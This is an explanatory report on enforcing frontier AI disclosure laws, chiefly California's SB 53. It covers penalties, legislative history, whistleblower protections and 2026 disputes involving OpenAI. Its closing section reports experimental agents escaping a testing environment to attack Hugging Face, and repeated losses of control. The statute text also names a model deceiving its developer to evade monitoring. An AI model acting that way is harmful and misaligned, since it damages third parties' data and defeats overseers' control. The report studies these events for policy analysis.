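# Who enforces frontier AI disclosure laws: attorneys general or private plaintiffs

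## Public and private enforcement of a disclosure law

Frontier AI disclosure laws are state statutes that require developers of the most compute-intensive AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious accidents to the government. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mainly target large frontier developers, companies that train such models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that under that law, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a model contributes to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars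 of damage). It must also publish a report before it deploys each new frontier model, and tell a state agency about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. These are mostly duties to disclose information, and the open question is who sues a company that fails to disclose it or makes false statements.

### Who can sue

Public enforcement is a suit by a government official, which for these laws means the state attorney general. The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and is elected in California, New York and Illinois. An attorney general can usually demand documents before suing, and then asks a court for a civil penalty, which the violator pays, usually to the state, whether or not the violation hurt anyone. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general may sue under SB 53 over its disclosure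 duties, which is called exclusive attorney-general enforcement.

A private right of action lets someone other than the government sue over a breach of a statute. *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) defines private enforcement as a government's choice to rely on private actors, either instead of officials or alongside them. American lawyers call a plaintiff who enforces a statute this way a "private attorney general", a phrase that *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Stephenson, 2005) traces to a 1943 opinion by Judge Jerome Frank. *Litigation and Reform* (Farhang, 2011) reports that private parties litigated about 97 percent of the more than 1.6 million suits enforcing federal laws over the preceding decade.

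A right to sue does little by itself. Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose, so a person with a $100 claim has little reason to spend $50,000 pursuing it. Legislatures can make such claims worth bringing through fee-shifting, statutory damages and class actions. Fee-shifting makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. In the one-way version common in civil rights and consumer law, a losing plaintiff does not normally pay the defendant's. Statutory damages give the plaintiff a fixed sum per violation without proof of the size of the loss. A class action combines many people's identical claims into one lawsuit. If a million users each have a $100 claim, the case is worth $100 million, and a lawyer will take it for a percentage.

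When each class member's claim is tiny, the lawyer is the real enforcer. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, treat the class action as a transfer of the members' claims to the lawyer, who sells them back to the defendant in a settlement while the members get little or nothing. Burbank and colleagues accept that compensation is often not a plausible goal for claims this small, but the suit can still deter violations. They also warn that statutory damages multiplied across a class can far exceed what any legislature wanted. That happened under the Truth in Lending Act, a disclosure law for consumer credit, and Congress responded by capping what a class could recover.

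Either private or public enforcement can be the stronger option. As Burbank and colleagues point out, a private right with poor incentives can produce less enforcement than a well-funded office with a determined head, and the reverse is just as possible.

### Why disclosure duties fit private plaintiffs badly

Suppose one developer never publishes a framework, and another publishes one that describes tests it does not run. A third loses control of a model for an afternoon, someone is hurt, and the developer does not disclose the incident.

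Anyone can check online whether a developer's safety framework is missing, but it is hard to name a person whom its absence has injured. A private plaintiff normally needs standing, meaning an injury of the kind that the court or statute recognises. A missing safety document harms everyone a little, because researchers cannot criticise the plan, officials cannot prepare and customers cannot compare developers. If a catastrophe follows years later, its victims will sue over the catastrophe, and will struggle to show that a better document would have prevented it. Legislatures can loosen the standing requirement to some extent. The citizen-suit clauses in federal environmental statutes let people sue over fairly tenuous injuries, within limits that the Supreme Court draws from Article III of the US Constitution.

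The invented tests raise a different difficulty, because only people at the company know about them. The same is true of the afternoon's accident, except that whoever was hurt also knows about it, though that person may not know that a model was involved or that the company had to report it to the state. Economists who write about enforcement put a lot of weight on who knows about a violation. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain the private enforcement of contract and accident law by what victims know. The victim of a breached contract knows who breached it, and a right to sue lets the victim use that knowledge. Where finding the violator takes effort, they expect public enforcement to do better, because rival private investigators would duplicate each other's work, none of them could capture the full value of a good information system, and the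 state does not want private parties using force to get evidence.

Court procedure makes this worse. A plaintiff gets the defendant's internal documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, which ordinarily begins only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), a federal complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible to survive that motion. Someone who suspects that a lab did not run its advertised tests therefore needs some evidence before they can use discovery to get more. An attorney general with subpoena power has much less of this problem, or none.

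Insiders could close the gap. The federal False Claims Act pays them to report fraud against the government. An informer files a complaint and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has sixty days to decide whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the informer receives a share of the recovery whether or not the department takes over. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks, but it does not let them sue on the state's behalf for a share of the penalty.

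### The expected penalty

The standard way to think about deterrence is a multiplication:

expected penalty = probability of enforcement × size of penalty

Polinsky and Shavell credit Gary Becker with the first formal economic statement of the problem, in 1968. A company that cares only about money breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If enforcement is certain, the right fine equals the harm. If violators are fined only with probability *p*, the fine must equal the harm divided by *p* to deter equally well. Landes and Posner give the example of a $10 theft with a $1,000 punishment and a 1% chance of conviction, which makes the expected punishment $10.

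SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the attorney general sued over one breach in ten and won the full amount each time, the expected penalty would be $100,000 per breach, or 0.02 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Any developer that saved more than that by skipping a risk assessment would gain financially. A false framework that raised the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand would do $1 million of expected harm, which the maximum penalty would only just cover even if enforcement were certain. These probabilities are invented, and a developer can be penalized for more than one violation. But because the penalty for each violation is capped, deterrence depends mostly on the probability of enforcement, which in turn depends on who may sue.

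The formula leaves out legal fees, bad press and nervous investors, all of which cost a company money and can follow from a lawsuit before any court has ruled. It also assumes that managers notice enforcement and respond to it. Burbank and colleagues estimate that in 2004 about one percent of the private employers covered by Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, faced a federal suit under it, or roughly one suit per employer per century. Title VII nevertheless produces more litigation than almost any other federal statute. If it deters discrimination, it must do so mainly because employers watch what happens to other employers, and some scholars doubt that busy managers notice much of that. However, there are few large frontier developers and they watch each other closely, so a single well-publicised suit might deter more effectively here than it would among a million employers.

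### The argument over private suits

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms investigate violations, prosecute them (including crimes) and keep the whole fine. A firm that lost would pay the defendant's legal costs. They favored this partly because a public official usually gains less from a conviction than the offender would lose, which leaves room for a bribe. An enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine.

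Landes and Posner replied that such a system would enforce too much. In the example of the $10 theft, the state chose a $1,000 fine so that it could catch only one thief in a hundred and save on police. If the $1,000 were paid to whoever caught the thief, private enforcers would keep entering the business until catching one more thief cost $1,000, and by then they would have pushed the detection rate above one percent. The expected punishment would exceed the harm, and society would be spending the money that the high fine was supposed to save. A public enforcer can keep the fine high without spending more to catch thieves.

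This result has two limits. Landes and Posner compare private enforcers with an ideal public one, and they say that a case for public enforcement would need a comparison with actual public enforcement. The result also depends on detection being costly. When everyone can see the violation and who committed it, private enforcers have nothing to overspend on, which is how Landes and Posner explain leaving accidents and contracts to private suits. A missing framework resembles a breached contract because the violation is easy to see, although it has no obvious victim. A false framework is more like theft because detecting it is costly.

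Much of the case for private suits rests on the shortcomings of public enforcers. Public enforcers have small budgets and many cases, so private plaintiffs add capacity at little direct cost to the state. Private plaintiffs also keep suing when officials lose interest. Stephenson cites research finding that nuclear power companies that spent more on lobbying were less likely to face enforcement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the Federal Trade Commission brought fewer antitrust actions against firms in the districts of its congressional overseers. Sant'Ambrogio (2019), in *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, adds that presidential administrations increasingly use their control over public enforcement to roll back laws that they cannot get Congress to repeal. Officials can also enforce a law too harshly, and Landes and Posner worried that governments would do this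 to their opponents with tax law. A private right of action weakens both kinds of abuse and gives industry less to gain from cuts to the enforcer's budget.

Private lawyers have also been better at trying new methods. In housing discrimination cases, private plaintiffs were the first to send matched pairs of applicants, one white and one from a minority group, to see whether a landlord treated them differently, and government agencies later copied them. Outside experts might do something similar for AI by testing a released model against its developer's published claims.

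Private plaintiffs choose cases that pay, which may not be the most important ones. A law firm may earn far more from a technical error in a widely read document, if it carries statutory damages, than from a concealed accident with one victim. Some suits have little merit and aim at a settlement (lawyers call them strike suits). If a defence costs $3 million, a defendant that expects to win may still pay $1 million to end the case. Such settlements do not establish whether the defendant broke the law, and they weaken the incentive to be careful because they raise costs for careful and careless developers alike.

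Legislatures also tend to write broad rules and trust officials not to enforce them foolishly. One of Landes and Posner's examples is police overlooking minor traffic infractions. A disclosure statute will inevitably be too broad in the same way, because its drafters can't say in advance which omissions from a safety framework are trivial. An attorney general can ignore trivial omissions, but a private plaintiff who can win money by suing over one has no reason to.

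The threat of enforcement may also make disclosures vaguer. A developer writes its own frontier AI framework, and a plaintiff could later show that a specific promise in it was false. A cautious company lawyer would therefore rather publish "we evaluate our models regularly" than name the test, the threshold and the date. Stephenson describes the same worry about industry standards generally, where firms grow reluctant to help write explicit rules if those rules may later serve as grounds for suing them. He mentions nursing homes, whose industry had cooperated in drafting regulations that plaintiffs then used as the basis for fraud claims. The mechanism is plausible, but this example doesn't establish how large the effect is. The effect isn't limited to private suits, because an attorney general can also check a framework for false promises, but private suits increase the number of people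 checking. How vague a company can be will depend partly on how much detail the statute demands.

Defenders of public enforcement also appeal to accountability. Voters can remove an attorney general who sues too often or too rarely, but they have no such control over a plaintiffs' firm. This argument has some force, although an elected official's incentives do not fully match the public's. Lemos and Minzner (2014) discuss the financial and reputational rewards that public enforcers pursue, and a famous AI company is an attractive defendant for an official who wants publicity.

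The argument that public enforcers have more expertise applies less well to state attorneys general. Stephenson, like most of this literature, has in mind federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which has its own scientists and decades of experience with the firms it regulates. A state attorney general runs a general law office. That office may hire people who understand model evaluations, but so may a plaintiffs' firm, and either way the case goes to a judge who probably doesn't understand them.

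The dispute over whether attorneys general can stand in for private plaintiffs is an old one. Fitzpatrick (2020) quotes a brief by law professors in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, the 2011 Supreme Court case on arbitration clauses that block class actions. In response to the fear that companies would escape liability, the professors pointed to oversight by state attorneys general and federal agencies. Such oversight works only if those offices have the money and the will. Bornstein (2019) argues that private and public enforcement in the United States have been shrinking together, as pleading standards, class-action doctrine and mandatory arbitration constrain private plaintiffs while economic and political pressure constrains public enforcers.

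### Five points of comparison

General theory does not settle who should enforce a disclosure law. It does show what to look at in a particular one:

1. Likelihood of enforcement: how probable it is that a breach leads to a suit, the first term in the expected-penalty formula.
2. Litigation risk for developers: what a suit can cost, in penalties, damages, settlements and legal fees, including the cost to a developer that has complied.
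3. Political discretion: how freely an official can drop, delay or pick cases for reasons unconnected with their merits.
4. The enforcer's resources: money and staff, and also the legal power to get documents out of a company before suing it.
5. Technical capacity: whether the enforcer can tell a sound safety framework from an empty one, and a real test result from an invented one.

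## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a tougher bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers have most of the duties, and only they can face civil penalties. When Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five large frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

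### The duties

A frontier AI framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The law leaves each developer to decide where the thresholds lie and which safeguards are good enough. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days, and comply with the framework.

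Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

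The law treats four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- a death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or getting unauthorized access to model weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

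The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident normally excludes a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. The July 2025 draft included such thefts, and Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the San Francisco Public Press that one should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. The final law does not require developers to report a theft outside the definition, so the attorney general cannot sue them for failing to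 report it.

### The penalty clause

A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document, or produces one that does not comply with the law;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
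- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. It "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General."

The word "only" excludes other government lawyers as well as private plaintiffs, which is unusual even among California's AI laws. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, which enforces a neighboring statute on AI transparency, lets a city attorney or county counsel sue as well as the attorney general. If the attorney general declines an SB 53 case, no other public office can collect the penalty. A city also cannot respond with its own rules, because SB 53 preempts any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

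SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause doesn't cover them. For example, a lab with $400 million in revenue would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk, but it couldn't be penalized under that clause.

The duty to follow one's own framework is the most substantive. It lets the state penalize a company for skipping a safety test it promised to run, even if no regulator required the test. The law excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that sincerely believed it had run every promised test could therefore escape a penalty for saying so and still owe one for any it missed. This gives its lawyers another reason to promise little. A company can also loosen a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

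The clause provides only monetary remedies. SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to seek an injunction, a court order that could make a developer publish a missing document or run a missing test. The law leaves remedies under other laws intact, so consumer lawyers may try to sue over the same breaches under those laws.

### How the legislature arrived at it

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July staff analysis, describes SB 1047's enforcement clause. The attorney general could have sought a penalty if a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offenses. The bill applied to models that cost over $100 million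 to train, so the limits for a model just above that line would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, damages (including punitive damages) and legal fees.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's scope because it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them. He did not object to strong penalties, writing that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable."

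SB 53 started in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after a working group that Newsom had convened recommended more transparency. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the July 8 text already let only the attorney general sue to enforce those duties, though it left the amount of the penalty blank. Exclusive enforcement was therefore Wiener's opening position, not a late concession to industry. With no private suit over disclosures to oppose, the companies' trade groups argued about the size of the penalty, what state of mind the law should require, and time to correct mistakes.

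The committee filled in the blank with a scale based on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. On September 5, legislators amended the bill to replace the scale with a single cap.

| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
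| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, lists this change as a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the San Francisco Public Press reported it as a tenfold reduction. The maximum fell that much only for a developer that knowingly creates a serious danger for the second time. It rose tenfold for a deliberate lie that endangers nobody and a hundredfold for an accidentally late report, which developers also lost the right to correct. The new clause still ties the amount to severity, so a court would presumably not fine anyone $1 million for a late report, but it could fine a developer much more for a first lie than the July version allowed.

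Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the lower cap on fines. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener's staff told the newspaper they could not say who had requested particular edits. The trade groups do not appear to have drafted the flat cap, because in September the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" was excessive.

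The good-faith exemption can be traced to a request from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies. In July they asked the legislature to prohibit false statements only if the developer made them "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". That wording would have required the attorney general to prove something about the developer's state of mind. The September amendments gave the coalition part of what it wanted by exempting false statements that are both honest and reasonable. A careless falsehood is still a violation. For example, an executive who repeats a test result without checking it may be honest but not reasonable. The text doesn't settle which side has to prove good faith.

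The same coalition asked twice for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the final law gives no such period. The coalition also asked the legislature to limit enforcement to material failures. The law applies that limit only to statements, which must be materially false or misleading to violate it.

### What a violation costs

The $1 million cap is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold. It equals about seventeen hours of revenue for a company at the threshold and less than an hour for a company with $10 billion in revenue. At the one-in-ten chance of enforcement assumed earlier, the expected penalty for a single breach is $100,000.

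SB 53 has no penalty for causing a catastrophe. Victims would have to sue under ordinary liability law, and the state could separately seek penalties for a false framework or a missing incident report. The San Francisco Public Press treated the penalty as the price of a catastrophe when it divided the cap by fifty casualties and got $20,000 per life.

The limit applies to each violation, so the total a developer could owe depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 does not define what makes up a single violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside firm test every model for biological-weapons risk before release. It skips the test for one model but writes in the transparency report that an outside firm carried it out. The developer has failed to follow its framework and has made a false statement about its compliance. The attorney general could add that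 the report doesn't comply with the law because it lacks a true account of the assessments. That would make three violations, or twelve if the developer did the same for four models.

Failing to publish a framework could count as one violation, since it is one document, or as a new violation each day. Other California laws address this explicitly. The AI transparency statute that city attorneys can enforce sets a penalty of $5,000 and treats each day as a separate violation. *Health and Safety Code section 44475.3*, which enforces website disclosures about carbon offsets, allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each day that information is missing or inaccurate, capped at $500,000 in total.

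With a 10 percent chance of enforcement and the maximum penalty every time, the counts work out as follows:

| Breach | Violations | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false statement | 1 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| A skipped test and a false report about it | 3 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| The same for four models | 12 | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| A framework missing for 90 days, counted daily | 90 | $90 million | $9 million |

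Counting each day as a separate violation would turn a small penalty into a serious one, but this reading is the hardest to defend. The clause penalizes a developer that "fails to publish" a document, which suggests one violation per document, and legislators who wanted daily penalties elsewhere specified them explicitly. The attorney general could reply that courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and that a single $1 million penalty would let a rich company pay the fine instead of publishing a framework. A developer would probably also dispute the count of three violations, arguing that the skipped test and the false report are part of the same misconduct.

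Even the penalties for twelve violations are a weak deterrent at these odds. If skipping the tests saved the developer $2 million in fees and delay, the developer would still gain on average unless the chance of enforcement rose above one in six. Enforcement will also be much more likely for a missing framework, which anyone can notice, than for an invented test.

### The whistleblower suit

SB 53 allows private suits only over its whistleblower protections. It bars frontier developers of any size from retaliating against certain employees for raising concerns, or using policies and contracts to silence them, and an employee can sue over a violation.

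The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They must also take the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list excludes journalists, outside researchers and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports.

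An employee who sues must first show that retaliation for the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's treatment of them. If they do, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can issue a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules. It must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence when deciding whether to issue the order. An appeal does not suspend the order. The court can also make the developer pay a winning employee's legal fees. The section sets no fixed sum in damages, but employees keep any remedies they have under other laws.

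Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for reporting such concerns anonymously. They must update the person who made the report on the investigation every month, and inform all officers and directors not accused in the report every quarter.

Critics think the law protects too few people. The San Francisco Public Press noted that it covers only people in critical safety roles and leaves out contractors. The bill's July version had included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers, board members and corporate officers. It had also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk for them. A firm hired to test a model may be the only outsider that knows the published results are wrong. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had argued in July that even protecting only people involved in assessing risk might cover a large group and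 invite abuse, and it asked the legislature not to classify contractors as employees.

The new whistleblower section covers only safety staff, but SB 53 confirms that other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, to report violations of SB 53. A sales engineer who discovers that the framework is false is therefore protected if they report it to the state. The engineer would have a much weaker claim after reporting a practice that is dangerous but legal, because the general law requires a suspected violation. The new section does not protect contractors.

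A retaliation suit can expose a false framework, since the employee will have to explain what they reported and why they believed it. But the suit concerns how the developer treated the employee, so winning it may get the employee their job back without making the developer correct anything it published.

### What outsiders can't see

Anyone checking a developer's claims has to start with its published documents, which the developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions protect, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so the attorney general would have to obtain them through the office's general investigative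 powers.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The July version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. In the act, the legislature justified the exemption on the ground that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable for a report about a weakness that attackers could still exploit. But the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers reports about year-old incidents that the developer has since resolved, for which the concern is less convincing.

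Even if SB 53 allowed private enforcement, the secrecy of incident reports would rule out most of it. A plaintiff who suspects that a developer hid an incident cannot find out from the state whether it received a report. Members of the public can report incidents themselves, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review those reports.

The attorney general's access to developers' reports is also limited. In the July version of the bill, developers reported incidents directly to the attorney general. The final law sends those reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may, but need not, pass them to other state agencies. The permission to share also covers employees' reports but does not mention the internal-use summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. As a result, the attorney general, who can sue, may lack evidence held by an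 office that cannot. Covered employees, however, can report directly to the attorney general.

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on the reports from covered employees. Both go to the legislature and the governor, and both must be anonymous and aggregated. Because there are only about five large developers, readers may be able to guess which company had a serious incident, but they won't be able to confirm it from the reports. Neither report has to state how many investigations the attorney general opened or why any of them ended without a suit, so readers couldn't tell from either one whether an attorney general had dropped a strong case for political reasons.

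### Money and staff

The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, told legislators in 2025 that it could not enforce the bill with its existing budget. *SB 53* (2025), an August cost analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, reports the department's estimate of $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions in the Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. That would be more than one position for each company the bill covered. Two maximum penalties a year would cover the cost.

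The estimate was for the July version, under which the department would also have received and reviewed the incident reports. For the final version, the Assembly floor analysis estimated that the department's costs would be at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired enforcement staff, and that the Office of Emergency Services would need perhaps a few million dollars a year.

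These figures are forecasts of need. Shortly before the final vote, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) recorded that the bill appropriated no money, so any enforcement funding had to come through the state budget. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. But that office also handles disaster response, homeland security and large grant programs, and the totals don't show whether anyone there works on AI incidents.

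Legislators had noticed that the Department of Justice might lack technical knowledge. Another bill that session, analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025), proposed a program to build AI expertise inside the department, with a designated team for legal and policy questions about AI. The July version of SB 53 would have partly addressed the problem by requiring each large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance, then sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days. The legislature removed the audits before the final vote, so the attorney general's staff and consultants have to make both judgments themselves.

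## California's attorney general and OpenAI in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the safety of its experiments, but his lawsuit concerns different events from the watchdog's accusation and relies on much older laws.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into risk categories and sets out the safeguards each category needs. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI was in effect saying that the model could help someone do significant damage by hacking.

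The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to the group, the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do, and OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

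OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests.

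The Midas Project answered that proxy tests couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, especially since OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI's good faith might excuse its statement that it had complied, but not its failure to apply the safeguards. That failure could cost OpenAI up to $1 million. OpenAI might argue that its clarification was a permitted change to the framework, but a remark in one model's safety report may not meet the law's requirements for such a change.

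If the court agreed with OpenAI about the wording, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. To do that, the attorney general would have to challenge the judgment of OpenAI's experts on something the company says nobody can yet measure properly.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Outsiders can't tell whether the office investigated and found no violation, is still investigating, or never started.

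There are good reasons to keep an investigation secret, since announcing one can damage an innocent company and gives a guilty one time to prepare. But the same office publicly announced an investigation of the same company seven months later, so it evidently can disclose investigations when it chooses.

The Midas Project had found the alleged breach by comparing two public documents. Since only the attorney general can sue over a framework, the group could only publicize its finding. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

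### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has said it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

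Other attorneys general responded before Bonta. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes a letter in which 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman to keep documents and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote in a multistate letter dated August 4 that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated.

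California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in early September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, about four months after the attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appeared to be the first by a US state over the incident.

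The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. Meanwhile, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls those assurances misleading and says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

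The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The total of 80 incidents doesn't show how many were serious, because "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent reaching a website it shouldn't have to the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish any of them. At most, the company would have had to report some confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The 53 missing incidents matter more to the claim that OpenAI misled people, since a company that publishes some of its failures may give the impression that it has published all the important ones.

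Bonta's investigators got that number before filing suit. A private plaintiff at the same stage would have had only the 27 public incidents, because private plaintiffs generally can't demand a company's records until they sue.

The subpoena powers had limits, though. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An attorney general who gets an answer like that can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Bonta can now also use discovery in the lawsuit, like any other plaintiff.

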